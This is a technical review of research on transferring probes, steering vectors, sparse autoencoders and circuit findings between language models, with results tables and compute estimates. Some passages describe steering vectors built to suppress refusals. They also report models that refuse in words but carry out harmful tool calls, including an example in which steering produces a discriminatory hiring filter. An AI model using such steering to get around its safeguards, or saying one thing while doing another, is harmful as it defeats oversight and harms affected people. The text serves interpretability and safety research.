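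The feature map then multiplies each blend by one matrix, shared across all layers, and adds a correction from a small two-layer network. Sharing the matrix saves a lot of weights, but it assumes that the two models' coordinates correspond in roughly the same way at every depth, apart from differences the correction can fix. The method trains all these parts together to minimise the squared error between predicted and actual activations, after rescaling each layer so that layers with large activations don't dominate the error.

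To transfer a steering vector with MATCHA, Sudakov and colleagues map a state into the space of the model that has the vector, add the vector there, and map the resulting change back. This requires a map in each direction, and the change can differ from one state to the next. Multiplying the vector by M wouldn't work, because the correction network makes MATCHA non-affine. Probes are simpler to transfer, since one can map the state and apply the probe to the result.

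### The retrieval metrics

Sudakov and colleagues trained maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The training data came from LIMA, a set of about 1,000 varied instructions, and they used only the last token of each prompt. They tested the maps on 300 new prompts with four metrics besides the squared error:

- Recall@1 (R@1): for how many prompts is the predicted activation closer to the true target activation than to that of any other prompt? Guessing would give 1 in 300.
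- Precision@1 (P@1): for how many prompts is the true activation closer to its own prediction than to any other prediction?
- Jaccard@5: how much do a prompt's five nearest neighbours in the source model overlap with its five nearest neighbours after mapping? This doesn't involve the true target activations, so a map can score well by preserving the source model's layout.
- Token-Jaccard@5: a similar overlap measure, computed after passing the activations through the target model's output layer.

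R@1 and P@1 can differ a lot for the same map. Suppose two prompts have true activations of 0 and 10, and the map predicts 6 and 9. Both predictions are closer to 10 than to 0, so only the second is nearest its own true activation, and R@1 is 50%. But each true activation is nearest its own prediction, so P@1 is 100%. A map that pulls its predictions towards the average, as ridge regression does, can therefore have a much lower R@1 than P@1.

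### Results on 42 pairs

These are the scores for the 18 pairs in which the target model has more layers than the source:

| Method | Source layers for each target layer | R@1 | P@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth, with MATCHA's feature map | One, fixed | 0.686 | 0.856 |
| CKA, with MATCHA's feature map | Blend of all, fixed | 0.567 | 0.464 |
| Command-V | One, fixed | 0.627 | 0.465 |
| HOT | Blend, fixed | 0.037 | 0.401 |
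| MATCHA | Blend of all, learned | 0.808 | 0.962 |

Sudakov and colleagues call this group smaller-to-bigger based on the number of layers. In three of the 18 pairs, the target model has more layers but fewer parameters than the source. One of these pairs goes from Llama 8B, with 32 layers, to Qwen2.5-3B, with 36.

The fairest comparison is between MATCHA and relative depth, because they use the same kind of feature map and differ only in how they choose layers. Learning the layer map raises R@1 by 0.12. Chance variation is too small to explain this: in models with equal numbers of layers, pairing by relative depth and counting back from the output should give the same map, and their R@1 scores differ by only 0.011. However, Sudakov and colleagues tried 72 combinations of training settings for MATCHA and six for relative depth, which somewhat favoured MATCHA.

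The other baselines are weaker tests of the ideas behind them. The CKA baseline weights source layers by a plain softmax over their CKA scores. Because these scores lie between 0 and 1, a perfectly matching layer gets at most 2.7 times the weight of a completely unrelated one. The baseline therefore averages over nearly the whole source model, and its poor result is only weak evidence against using CKA to pick a single best layer.

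Command-V fits each regression on fewer prompts than the source model has dimensions, and the description includes no ridge penalty, so it probably overfits. From the 1B to the 3B Llama model, its squared error is seven times that of relative depth, but its R@1 is better, at 0.904 against 0.783. This can happen if most of the error lies in directions where the true activations hardly vary. An error in those directions moves the prediction about equally far from all of them, so it doesn't change which is nearest. Command-V has the highest R@1 of any method on seven of the 42 pairs. A ridge regression for each pair of layers, the simplest method, would have been useful to include in the comparison.

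MATCHA's gains are largest between models from different families. Maps to and from Gemma are consistently worse than the others, and their layer correspondence is less clear.

### One layer or a band of layers?

In the learned layer maps, early target layers use early source layers and late target layers use late source layers, with each target layer using several adjacent source layers. Around the middle of the network, these source layers are often at a different relative depth from the target layer, especially when the two models have different numbers of layers.

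Sudakov and colleagues conclude that the correspondence between layers is inherently many-to-many. To test this, they kept only the highest-weighted source layer for each target layer, which made every retrieval score worse. But they did this after training, and a feature map trained on blends of layers will do badly on a single layer. A better test would be to train a map that selects one source layer for each target layer from the start.

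Neighbouring layers have similar residual streams because each layer adds only a little, so averaging several of them may just give a less noisy input. A band therefore also doesn't show that one target layer's computation is split across several source layers.

They also argue that the right correspondence depends on the prompt, because versions of MATCHA with a fixed layer map did worse on average. However, a fixed map made by averaging MATCHA's layer maps over a set of prompts had the lowest squared error of any method on 21 of the 42 model pairs, compared with 15 for the full MATCHA. The averaged map fails badly on some other pairs. From Qwen2.5-3B to Gemma-2 2B, its R@1 is 0.28, against 0.78 for MATCHA. But a version trained with fixed keys reaches 0.74 on the same pair, so letting the layer map change with the prompt seems to help only a little there.

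### Moving a hallucination probe

To test whether the maps are useful beyond retrieval, Sudakov and colleagues trained probes to detect wrong answers to trivia questions. They chose the best probe in one model, mapped another model's activations into the first model's space, and applied the probe there. They measured the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

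| Method | From more layers to fewer | Equal layers | From fewer layers to more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 0.654 | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Counting back from the output | 0.634 | 0.647 | – |
| CKA | 0.593 | 0.549 | 0.597 |
| Command-V | 0.605 | 0.589 | 0.601 |
| HOT | 0.639 | 0.642 | 0.652 |
| MATCHA | 0.658 | 0.683 | 0.693 |

MATCHA has the highest score in every column. These averages mostly reflect transfer between families, which accounts for 13 of the 18 pairs in each of the outer columns and four of the six in the middle. Within-family pairs are too few to drive the result. (MATCHA also did better than the fixed pairings when Sudakov and colleagues transferred steering vectors that suppress refusals.)

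The last column, where MATCHA leads relative depth by 0.029, gives results for applying a large model's probe to a small model. Someone who has found a probe in a small model and wants to use it on a large one needs the opposite map, from the large model's activations into the small model's space. The first column gives results for that map. MATCHA's lead there is only 0.004, which is less than the variation between its training runs, so the learned layer map makes no measurable difference for this purpose.

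HOT retrieves the right prompt only about 4% of the time (R@1), compared with about 70% for relative depth, but their probe results are close. A probe uses only one direction, so it can still work when the map gets most of the others wrong.

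## Which findings survive the move between activation spaces?

A map must preserve more information to transfer some findings than to transfer a probe. A sparse autoencoder contains thousands of directions, and a tool that describes activations in words depends on most of the information in those activations. Judging how much of a finding has survived requires comparing it with a native one, meaning the same kind of finding made in the target model itself, because a transferred finding can have some effect in the target even if much of it has been lost.

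### Refusals and multiple-choice answers in Gemma

Bello and colleagues moved steering vectors between Gemma-2 2B and 9B. To get a vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests, they took the model's average activation on 128 ordinary instructions and subtracted its average on 128 harmful requests. They then steered with a range of strengths and had GPT-4.1 rate each response as harmless or harmful. They report that the 2B model's vector has the same effect in the 9B model as the 9B model's own vector, and that the reverse transfer works too. But each point on their curves averages only 15 responses, which gives a standard error of up to 13 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

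They also steered the 9B model on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about its attitudes, such as whether it would maximise its goals by working unobserved. For each question, they measured the difference between the logits of the two answers, once with the native vector and once with the mapped one. The correlation between the two sets of differences ranges from 0.73 to 0.98 across tasks.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the same model answers the same questions both times. Suppose the unsteered logit differences on four questions are −2, 0, 1 and 3, and the native vector raises each by 1. A mapped vector that does nothing leaves them unchanged, but the correlation between the native-vector and mapped-vector results is still exactly 1. The mean squared error would reveal this. It is small on every task (0.005 to 0.096), but the results table doesn't include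 the size of the native vector's effect for comparison. Sending a random 2B vector through the same map would have been a good control, especially since Bello and colleagues add the map's offset to every vector they move.

Bello and colleagues mention a concurrent study by Oozeer and others, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), which reports mixed or negative results for affine maps and mainly uses a nonlinear map instead.

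### Twenty languages

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, give a much more detailed comparison for the same two sizes of Gemma. For each of 20 European languages, they subtracted the model's average activation on English text from its average on that language. They steered with the result on 163 prompts, none of which asked for a particular language, and counted the responses in the right one. Without steering, at most 1% were. These are some of the results:

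| Language | 9B, native vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, native vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Portuguese | 9% | 62% | 76% | 63% |

Over all 20 languages, the native vectors succeed 32% of the time in the 9B model and the mapped ones 22%, but the French results suggest that something went wrong with the native test. The 9B model's French vector works badly in the 9B model and very well in the 2B model, so the vector itself seems fine. The 9B model can also be steered into French, since the 2B model's vector does it. The ten languages with the weakest native results in the 9B model are in consecutive rows, from Finnish to Romanian, of a table sorted by language code.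 That looks more like a fault in part of the experiment, or a badly set steering strength, than a real difference between the languages.

On the other ten languages, the native vectors average 58% and the mapped ones 20%. German and Spanish transfer almost completely, Swedish partly, and most of the others hardly at all.

Chen and colleagues found that languages more common in web text tend to transfer better. The 2B and 9B models each have a Czech vector that works in its own model, but the map between the models does not preserve it. This is evidence against the explanation that rare languages transfer worse because the small model represents them poorly. They fitted the map on OpenWebText, which is mostly English, so it had little chance to learn the directions for Czech. Refitting it on multilingual text would test this explanation.

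Their attempts to transfer vectors for following formatting instructions were also less successful. They suspect the cause is the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, which don't occur in web text and weren't in the map's training data.

### From 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covers the largest gap in model size. Reasoning models often interrupt a solution to check it, typically in a paragraph that starts with "Wait". Vitenko looked for a direction that makes Qwen3 models do this less.

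The steering direction comes from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained on another model's activations. The verbalizer turns an activation into a written explanation, and the reconstructor turns the explanation back into an activation. Vitenko trained a pair on Qwen3-1.7B and took one solution with 35 points where the model was about to write a doubt about its own work. At each point, Vitenko edited the explanation so that it predicted an ordinary next step instead of a doubt, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The steering direction is the average difference between the two reconstructed activations across the 35 points. During a new solution, VERS adds it at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens.

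Vitenko fitted a ridge regression from the 1.7B model to each of three larger ones and moved the direction with it. (In the names of the two largest, the second number is the number of parameters active for each token.)

| Model | Strength | Tokens saved, 400 MATH problems | Change in accuracy | Tokens saved, 128 competition problems | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (source) | 1.0 | 30.2% | −2.1 points | 14.1% | −7.0 points |
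| Qwen3-8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.5 | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The savings on the MATH problems are very similar across sizes, partly because Vitenko selected for this. He tuned the strength for each larger model on separate problems and, among the strengths that reduced accuracy only slightly, chose the one whose saving was closest to the 1.7B model's. The table therefore shows that the direction can shorten reasoning at every size, but not that it works equally well at every size. The strengths are also large. At a strength of 1.5, the added vector is 1.5 times as long as the activation it is added to.

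Random directions from the 1.7B model, sent through the same maps, made solutions 4–7% longer. So neither a large perturbation alone nor maps that turn every vector into a useful one can explain the shorter solutions. The Gemma study did not include this control.

This direction has no native version in the larger models, because building one would require training an autoencoder on each. Vitenko instead compared it with a simpler direction that can be built in any model: the average activation before ordinary paragraphs minus the average before "Wait" paragraphs. On the MATH problems, the 8B model's own simple direction saves 26.7% of tokens, and the one mapped from the 1.7B model saves 22.0%. On the competition problems, they save 8.8% and 8.7%. So the simple direction loses at most about a fifth of its effect when moved from 1.7B to 8B.

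All four models lose accuracy on the competition problems, and the source model loses the most, so the transfer between models didn't cause the loss. The direction seems to suppress useful checks along with useless ones, and it keeps this flaw when transferred.

### Harmful tool calls

A model that can operate software may refuse a request in words and carry it out anyway. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, looked for activation directions behind this behaviour. They gave the model harmful requests and the tools to carry them out, and recorded the activation just before each response. They computed the direction as a weighted sum of these activations, with positive weights for inputs that led to harmful tool calls more often than average and negative weights for the rest.

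They moved directions from Qwen3.5-9B to 27B, from Ministral-3 8B to 14B and from Llama-3.1 8B to 70B, and report that the interventions transfer. In one example, a user asks the 14B Ministral model to filter out job applicants from state schools and poor neighbourhoods. The model refuses. With its native direction, it proposes the filter, and with the direction from the 8B model it proposes nearly the same filter. (The headline result, a drop of 21.95 percentage points in harmful calls, comes from moving a direction between languages within the 8B Llama model, so it doesn't measure transfer between sizes.)

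Two features of the method limit what it can transfer. Bonás and colleagues fitted the maps on harmless requests only and kept the 256 directions along which each model's activations vary most. If the difference between harmful and harmless calls barely shows up on harmless requests, those directions may not capture much of it. They also chose the layer in each larger model by training a probe on that model's own harmful responses, so anyone who wants to use the small model's direction has to study the large model's behaviour first.

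### Reading a concept and changing it

The studies described so far stay within one model family. Sadeghi and Becker moved directions across families, between Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3 12B, and compared probes with steering vectors.

The two can differ even within one model. Let d be the difference between a model's average activations on texts with and without a concept, and let Σ be the covariance of the activations within each group. Sadeghi and Becker study a family of directions:

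w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d

A large λ gives the mean difference d, which many researchers use for steering. A small λ gives less weight to dimensions in which texts of the same group vary a lot. For example, suppose d = (1, 1), and the variance within each group is 9 in the first dimension and 1 in the second. With λ = 0, w is proportional to (0.11, 1), so the probe is more accurate because it almost ignores the noisy first dimension. But texts with the concept differ from the others equally in both dimensions, so pushing along w barely changes the first.

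In tests of truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, the best probe was never the best steering direction. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect, but for sentiment it steered about as well. These comparisons of steering held side effects equal, measured by how much each direction changed the model's predictions on neutral text, so a direction couldn't score higher just by disturbing the model more.

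They then moved the best probe and the mean difference into the other two models, using a different rule for each, and compared them with the native versions. Two concepts and six ordered pairs of models gave twelve comparisons. The moved probes kept 81–91% of the native probes' advantage over chance, while the moved mean differences kept 44–93% of the native steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

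Part of this gap comes from measuring probes by AUC, which can't exceed 1, so good probes bunch together near the top. On a scale without a ceiling, the moved probes kept 65–79% and beat steering in 9 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker describe the result as a tendency, and nine of the 12 cases are inconclusive by the criteria they set in advance.

The tendency makes sense, though. If the map rotates a direction 45° away from the useful one, a push of the same length moves the activation only 71% as far along the useful direction and also disturbs something else. A probe with the same error can still rank nearly all texts correctly if the texts don't vary much along the wrong part of its direction.

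Their third concept, "unknown", separates questions that a model can't answer from those it can. Steering with the native direction made the models say "I don't know" more often on questions where they would otherwise have guessed wrongly and inconsistently. The increase was 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Directions moved from the other models produced 30–79% of the native increase. But random directions with the same side effect produced increases of 7, 9 and 1 points, or up to 30% of the native increase, so the weakest of the moved directions may be hardly better than random ones.

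### A dictionary of features

Before moving any SAEs, Chen and colleagues tested how much of an entire activation survives the move. They ran text through the first layers of a small model, mapped the result into a larger model of the same family, and ran the larger model's remaining layers on it. With Gemma 2B and 9B, the next-token loss was 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model alone and 2.36 for the 9B. With Pythia 70M and 160M, the combination was also worse than either model alone, and with GPT-2 Small and Medium it matched the small one. Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the intact models. That overstates the match for Gemma, where the loss is 0.92 higher than the 9B model's, so the typical probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.5.

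To move an SAE, one needs both of the rules for moving directions. The SAE's encoder detects each feature with a direction that works like a probe, and its decoder writes the feature with a direction that works like a steering vector. Applied to a larger model, the moved SAE does three things:

1. It maps the larger model's activation down into the small model's space.
2. It breaks the result into features there and reassembles them.
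3. It maps the reconstruction back up.

All the maps are affine, so folding them into the SAE's weights gives an ordinary SAE for the larger model without training one. The table below shows how well this SAE performs. The loss columns give the increase in next-token loss when a reconstruction replaces the real activation. In the last of these columns, the reconstruction comes from mapping the activation to the smaller model's space and back, without the SAE.

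| Models | Variance unexplained, SAE on its own model | Variance unexplained, moved SAE | Rise in loss, SAE on its own model | Rise in loss, moved SAE | Rise in loss, maps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 Small to Medium | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2 2B to 9B | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

(The comparison here is with the source SAE on the source model, not with a native SAE on the larger one.)

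The transferred SAEs perform too poorly to use as they are. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the limit set by the small model's width. But the same limit applies when the maps are used without an SAE, and they do little damage then. In the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs, the SAE and the maps do far more damage together than the sum of what each does alone.

The training of the maps may explain this. Chen and colleagues trained the upward and downward maps to undo each other, which could lead the downward map to store information about the large model in directions that the small model hardly uses, where the upward map can recover it. The SAE learned only to reconstruct the small model's usual activations, so it would discard that information.

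A moved SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia 160M, an SAE that started from the moved weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less compute than one that started from random weights, even including the compute used to fit the maps. Chen and colleagues found a similar gain on GPT-2 Medium but didn't run the experiment on Gemma. The features also rotated less during training when they started from moved weights, so many were already near their final directions. With small dictionaries, training saved less compute than fitting the maps required. Their fitted curves of error against compute also fall more slowly from the moved start, which suggests that the advantage shrinks in longer runs.

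### Which features move well

Chen and colleagues divided the SAE features into structural and semantic ones to see which kind transfers. They had a language model rewrite each sentence five times with the same structure but different content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They counted a feature as structural if it was active in all the versions, like one that responds to the last comma in a list, and as semantic if it was active in only some of them, like one for food.

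Chen and colleagues scored each feature by how closely its contribution to the next token in the small model tracked the transferred feature's contribution in the large one. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. They suggest that larger models use much of their extra width for increasingly specific meanings, while the structural part stays similar. The language results fit the same pattern, since German transferred almost intact and Czech was lost, but the text used to train the map is probably responsible for that difference. The training text might also explain the semantic results, because specific topics appear in text less often than structural elements such as commas.

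Some features with a known function inside the model also survive the move, at least in part. Two features in GPT-2 Small write to directions that the output layer maps almost to zero, which lets them change how confident the model is without favouring any particular token. Both still do this after the move to GPT-2 Medium. A third feature switches an attention head off by making it attend to the first token of the text. In GPT-2 Medium, the moved feature switches off one head in the same way but has the opposite effect on another.

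When probes that used a handful of SAE features were transferred from Pythia 70M to 160M without retraining, they beat random features on most of the eight simple classification datasets. They did badly at recognising programming languages and human languages. Retraining the probes on the same transferred features fixed this, so the features contained the necessary information, but the original probes could not use it.

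### An explainer for another model

The autoencoder behind VERS is the most demanding thing transferred in these studies. Vitenko mapped activations from Qwen3-8B and 30B-A3B down to the 1.7B model, had the verbalizer describe them and the reconstructor rebuild them, and mapped the result back up. The share of variance explained was 0.334 for the 8B model and 0.386 for the 30B, compared with 0.632 for the autoencoder on its own model. The maps alone reach 0.584 and 0.686. Multiplying these by 0.632 gives 0.37 and 0.43, slightly above the final scores, so most of the loss comes from the combined errors of the maps and the autoencoder.

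A better test is whether the explanations describe the larger model or just the text it was given. Vitenko gave the same text to the 1.7B model and a larger one (8B or 30B), and measured how likely each was to express doubt next at about 964 paragraph breaks. If the explainer can read the larger model, its explanations of the two models should differ in the same direction as the models' behaviour. They did, but only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.09–0.19 for the 8B model and 0.07–0.12 for the 30B.

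The explainer's output therefore mostly describes what any model would represent about the passage. This seriously limits its use in safety work, where researchers want to know how the larger model differs from the smaller one.

### Size, family and kind of finding

Size matters less in these results than one might expect. VERS works across a 138-fold gap in parameters, while Czech doesn't transfer from Gemma 2B to 9B. But VERS is a single direction whose strength is retuned for each model, so it can't show how transfer declines with size. Measuring that would require moving the same vectors to models of several sizes, with the side effect held constant, and comparing each with a native vector.

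The evidence about the effect of model family is also indirect. Sadeghi and Becker moved mean differences between similarly sized models from different families, and these lost between 7% and 56% of their effect. Vitenko's simple direction lost at most about 18% when moved within one family, from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-8B. These results are consistent with Sudakov and colleagues' finding that maps between families have larger errors, but the two steering studies used different concepts and measures.

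The kind of finding makes a clearer difference. Probes lose the least in transfer, steering vectors lose more, and whole dictionaries need further training. The explainer recovers information about the text better than information about the model. How common a concept is in the text used to fit the map seems to matter at least as much as the kind of finding. It separates good transfers from bad ones even within a single pair of models, where size and family don't vary.

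### Does the target use the moved direction itself?

A small model's vector for a concept might steer a large model without lying along the direction that the large model normally uses for that concept. The large model might respond through some other pathway, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed that a learned map can create such a pathway even within a single model. This matters a great deal for claims that both models represent the concept in the same way, but not much to someone who only wants to change behaviour.

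Most of the experiments don't show that the target model itself uses the transferred direction. Random controls, like Vitenko's, show only that the effect depends on the particular direction. Matching the native vector's effect is better evidence, but two directions can have similar effects for different reasons. In Qwen3-1.7B, Vitenko's edited direction and the simple mean difference each removed about 90% of the paragraphs that expressed doubt, but the first shortened the model's reasoning by 55% and the second by 27%, so they don't do the same thing.

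Bello and colleagues have the data to compare the two vectors question by question, which would be more informative than comparing averages. If they first subtracted the unsteered answers from the steered ones, the correlation between the two vectors' effects would show whether the mapped vector changes the same answers as the native one, by similar amounts.

The strongest test is to delete the moved direction from the large model's activations instead of adding it. If the model uses that direction, the behaviour should weaken without any steering. Chen and colleagues tested this for the feature that switches off an attention head. When they deleted its contribution to one head in GPT-2 Medium, the head attended less to the first token, as expected if the feature had been keeping its attention there. This is good evidence that the larger model uses that direction for the same purpose, but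 it covers only one feature and one head.

For a steering vector, one could also split the mapped vector into a part along the native vector and a part perpendicular to it. If only the first part steers, the map has reproduced the direction that researchers would have found in the larger model anyway. If the second part steers just as well, the transfer also works through a different direction. Even the first result would not be conclusive, because the native vector is only a difference between averages, and Sadeghi and Becker's results show that the direction that best reveals a concept can be far from the one that best changes it.

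## Is it cheaper than analysing the larger model directly?

Shao and colleagues point out that DFA saves compute only if researchers reuse the same matrix, W, on many tasks, because training W takes many clean and corrupted runs of the target model. They don't report run times or say how many tasks it takes to save as much compute as training uses, but we can roughly estimate this number by counting passes through the model.

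### The break-even point

DFA starts to pay off after this many new tasks:

new tasks = training cost / (direct attribution cost per task − source attribution cost per task)

Every new task still requires running the source model to get importance scores. Multiplying those scores by W adds almost no compute. This step takes 369,600 multiplications from the 1B to the 3B Llama model, while the 3B model does about 3 billion to process a single token.

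One unit of compute here is one forward pass of the target model on one prompt, and a backward pass counts as two units. Direct attribution using integrated gradients with five steps needs a clean pass, a corrupted pass, and a forward and a backward pass at each step. That makes 2 + 5 × 3 = 17 units per pair of prompts, or 17,000 for a task with 1,000 pairs.

DFA needs a clean pass, a blended pass and a backward pass for each training example, for a total of 4 units. In the held-out regime, Shao and colleagues train W on between 30,880 and 65,170 examples. Going through 60,000 examples once would take 240,000 units.

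With a 1B source and a 3B target, DFA breaks even on compute after about 21 tasks. Running the source takes roughly a third as much compute as running the target, so DFA saves about 11,300 of the 17,000 units needed to analyse each task directly, against 240,000 units upfront. With an 8B target, the source takes about an eighth as much compute as the target, and DFA breaks even after about 16 tasks. Even if running the source took no compute, DFA would need about 14 tasks to break even, more than the six that Shao and colleagues use in total.

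Two units may be too high a count for a backward pass, because neither method needs gradients for the model's own weights. Counting it as one unit would lower the compute estimates for both methods and only change the 14 tasks to 15.

Other assumptions matter more. Each further pass over the training data adds 240,000 units. But W may not need 60,000 examples. If 10,000 were enough, DFA would break even after about four tasks on the 1B-to-3B pair. Shao and colleagues don't test how faithfulness depends on the amount of training data, which would be one of the most useful experiments for anyone who wants to save compute.

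The estimate also leaves out the source scores for the training tasks. With five tasks and 1,000 pairs each, including them raises the break-even point for 1B to 3B by only 2.5 tasks. But if each of the 60,000 training examples needed its own source scores, the source model alone would use 340,000 units, more than the target model.

DFA looks much better when compared with exact patching. Patching each of the 3B model's 700 components on 1,000 prompts takes about 700,000 forward passes for a single task, so DFA would save compute even if it were used for only one task.

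### Memory and checking

DFA still requires enough memory to backpropagate through the target model, because that is how researchers train W. They have to keep the model's intermediate activations in memory as well as its weights, and also store the clean activations for the blend. A group that can't fit a backward pass through a 70-billion-parameter model therefore can't use DFA or attribution patching on it.

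Later users would not face the barrier if a well-equipped group trained and published W, because they could predict target circuits by running only the small model. They would still need the large model to check a predicted circuit, but only for forward passes, which take much less memory.

Checking the circuits takes a lot of compute, though. A full CPR measurement at MIB's ten circuit sizes takes about 11 forward passes per pair, one for each of the nine partial circuits plus the clean and corrupted runs. With 1,000 test pairs, this adds 11,000 units to both methods. Direct attribution then takes 28,000 units per task and DFA about 16,700 once W exists, so the saving falls from 67% to 40%. Testing fewer sizes would take less compute, but skipping the check would be risky because DFA's circuits range from fairly faithful to useless.

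DFA also needs matched clean and corrupted prompts for every new task, just as direct attribution does. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that writing these pairs is the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a standard set of tasks. Their toolkit has 15 built-in circuit-discovery tasks, fewer than DFA needs to break even in the estimates above.

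### Cheaper direct attribution

Direct attribution may also need fewer than 17,000 units per task. Seth and colleagues used 256 examples to compare discovery methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. Edge attribution with integrated gradients took 87 seconds, including the evaluation, while ACDC's edge-by-edge search took 3,322 seconds. These times are for a very small model, but they show how much the running time of circuit discovery depends on the method.

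RelP, Jafari and colleagues' variant of attribution patching, needs only one backward pass. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but simplifies the backward pass by holding the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step, and the gate inside the activation function constant. It also halves the gradient where two signals are multiplied, so that the total attribution stays the same from layer to layer.

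For example, the activation function SiLU multiplies its input x by the sigmoid of x. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. If the corrupted input is 0, its output is 0, so the true effect of the swap is 1.76. The ordinary gradient at x = 2 is 1.09, so attribution patching estimates 2 × 1.09 = 2.18. RelP holds the sigmoid at 0.88 and gets 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, which is exact. But with a corrupted input of 1, the true effect is 1.03, and the ordinary gradient's estimate of 1.09 is closer than RelP's 0.88.

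RelP also does well outside MIB. Arora and colleagues compared it with integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of prompts for each of four versions of the task. RelP gave more faithful circuits in almost every setting, although it didn't improve circuits made of SAE features from the residual stream.

One forward pass per prompt and one backward pass make 4 units per pair. The table shows what these cheaper options do to DFA's break-even point, assuming that researchers use the same method and number of pairs on the source model:

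| Direct attribution on the target | Cost per task | Tasks to break even, 1B to 3B | Tasks to break even, 1B to 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps, 1,000 pairs | 17,000 | 21 | 16 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps, 256 pairs | 4,352 | 83 | 63 |
| RelP, 1,000 pairs | 4,000 | 90 | 69 |
| RelP, 300 pairs | 1,200 | 300 | 229 |

All four rows use the assumption that training W still takes 240,000 units. Few researchers study 300 behaviours in one model, so if RelP also works well on whole components and on tasks like those of Shao and colleagues, it removes most of the efficiency argument for DFA.

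### Learning a circuit by regression

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method that needs no backward pass. It records the activations of the chosen components during ordinary forward passes. It then predicts each component's activation as a weighted sum of the activations of earlier components, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The connections with non-zero weights form the circuit.

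Yin and colleagues tested this on 17 transformers from InterpBench, a set of small models with known circuits. They counted how many edges each method got wrong and how long it took on one GPU:

| Method | Average number of wrong edges | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 s |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 2.98 | 49.1 s |

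CircuitLasso is about as accurate as integrated gradients here and takes a third of the time. Yin and colleagues left RelP out of the comparison because, they say, it has the same run time as integrated gradients. But Arora and colleagues count one backward pass for RelP and ten for integrated gradients. RelP's run time should therefore be closer to that of plain attribution patching, which would probably make CircuitLasso about twice as fast as RelP rather than three times.

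On larger models, Yin and colleagues looked for SAE features that carry gender information in a classifier that predicts someone's profession from a biography. For Gemma-2 9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and SHIFT, an intervention-based method, took 908, not counting the time people spent interpreting the features. Removing the features CircuitLasso found gave slightly better profession predictions than removing those SHIFT found. But this test used the features of a single layer, so it doesn't show that CircuitLasso can find a whole circuit in a 9B model this quickly. The amount of computation the regression needs grows with the square of the number of components, and they can guarantee that their method is faster only when the prompts are long enough relative to the number of locations studied.

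The other weakness is that CircuitLasso finds edges without intervening on the model. Two components can rise and fall together because they respond to the same text, without either affecting the other. In GPT-2 Small, CircuitLasso connected a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst, and Yin and colleagues attribute this to a spurious correlation in the data. I would therefore use the method to narrow down the candidate edges and then test them by patching.

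### Learning how to search

Like DFA, *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) spreads the compute for circuit discovery over many tasks, but within a single model. It uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that removes edges from GPT-2 Small until only a circuit is left. At each step, the policy can remove between 1 and 30 edges, remove all the remaining edges out of one component, or stop. A forward pass then measures how faithful the remaining circuit is. The policy earns more reward for smaller circuits and is penalised for circuits below a target level of faithfulness.

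For each behaviour, the policy chooses among only 3,000 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges, which are first selected by attribution with integrated gradients. Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours: four variants each of the indirect-object task, year completion and documenting the arguments of a Python function. He then froze it and used it on seven new behaviours, such as completing acronyms and choosing a pronoun.

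This transfer works reasonably well. On the pronoun task, the frozen policy finds a circuit that matches the full model almost perfectly, scoring 0.997 on Khadka's measure of faithfulness, which compares full output distributions. On a simple syllogism, it scores 0.83. For the six new behaviours whose important components earlier researchers had identified, the policy's circuits contain all or nearly all of those components.

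But training the policy takes about 600,000 passes, and each use takes about 2,500. ACDC takes 6,600 passes on average on the seven new behaviours, so the policy saves about 4,200 per behaviour and would have to be used on about 144 behaviours to make up for its training. Further training on each new behaviour makes the circuits smaller and more faithful, but adds about 40,000 passes each time, which is more than ACDC takes. ACDC's circuits are also smaller than the policy's on nine of the ten behaviours in the comparison. Khadka doesn't claim to save compute overall and presents the work as evidence that a model can learn a reusable search procedure.

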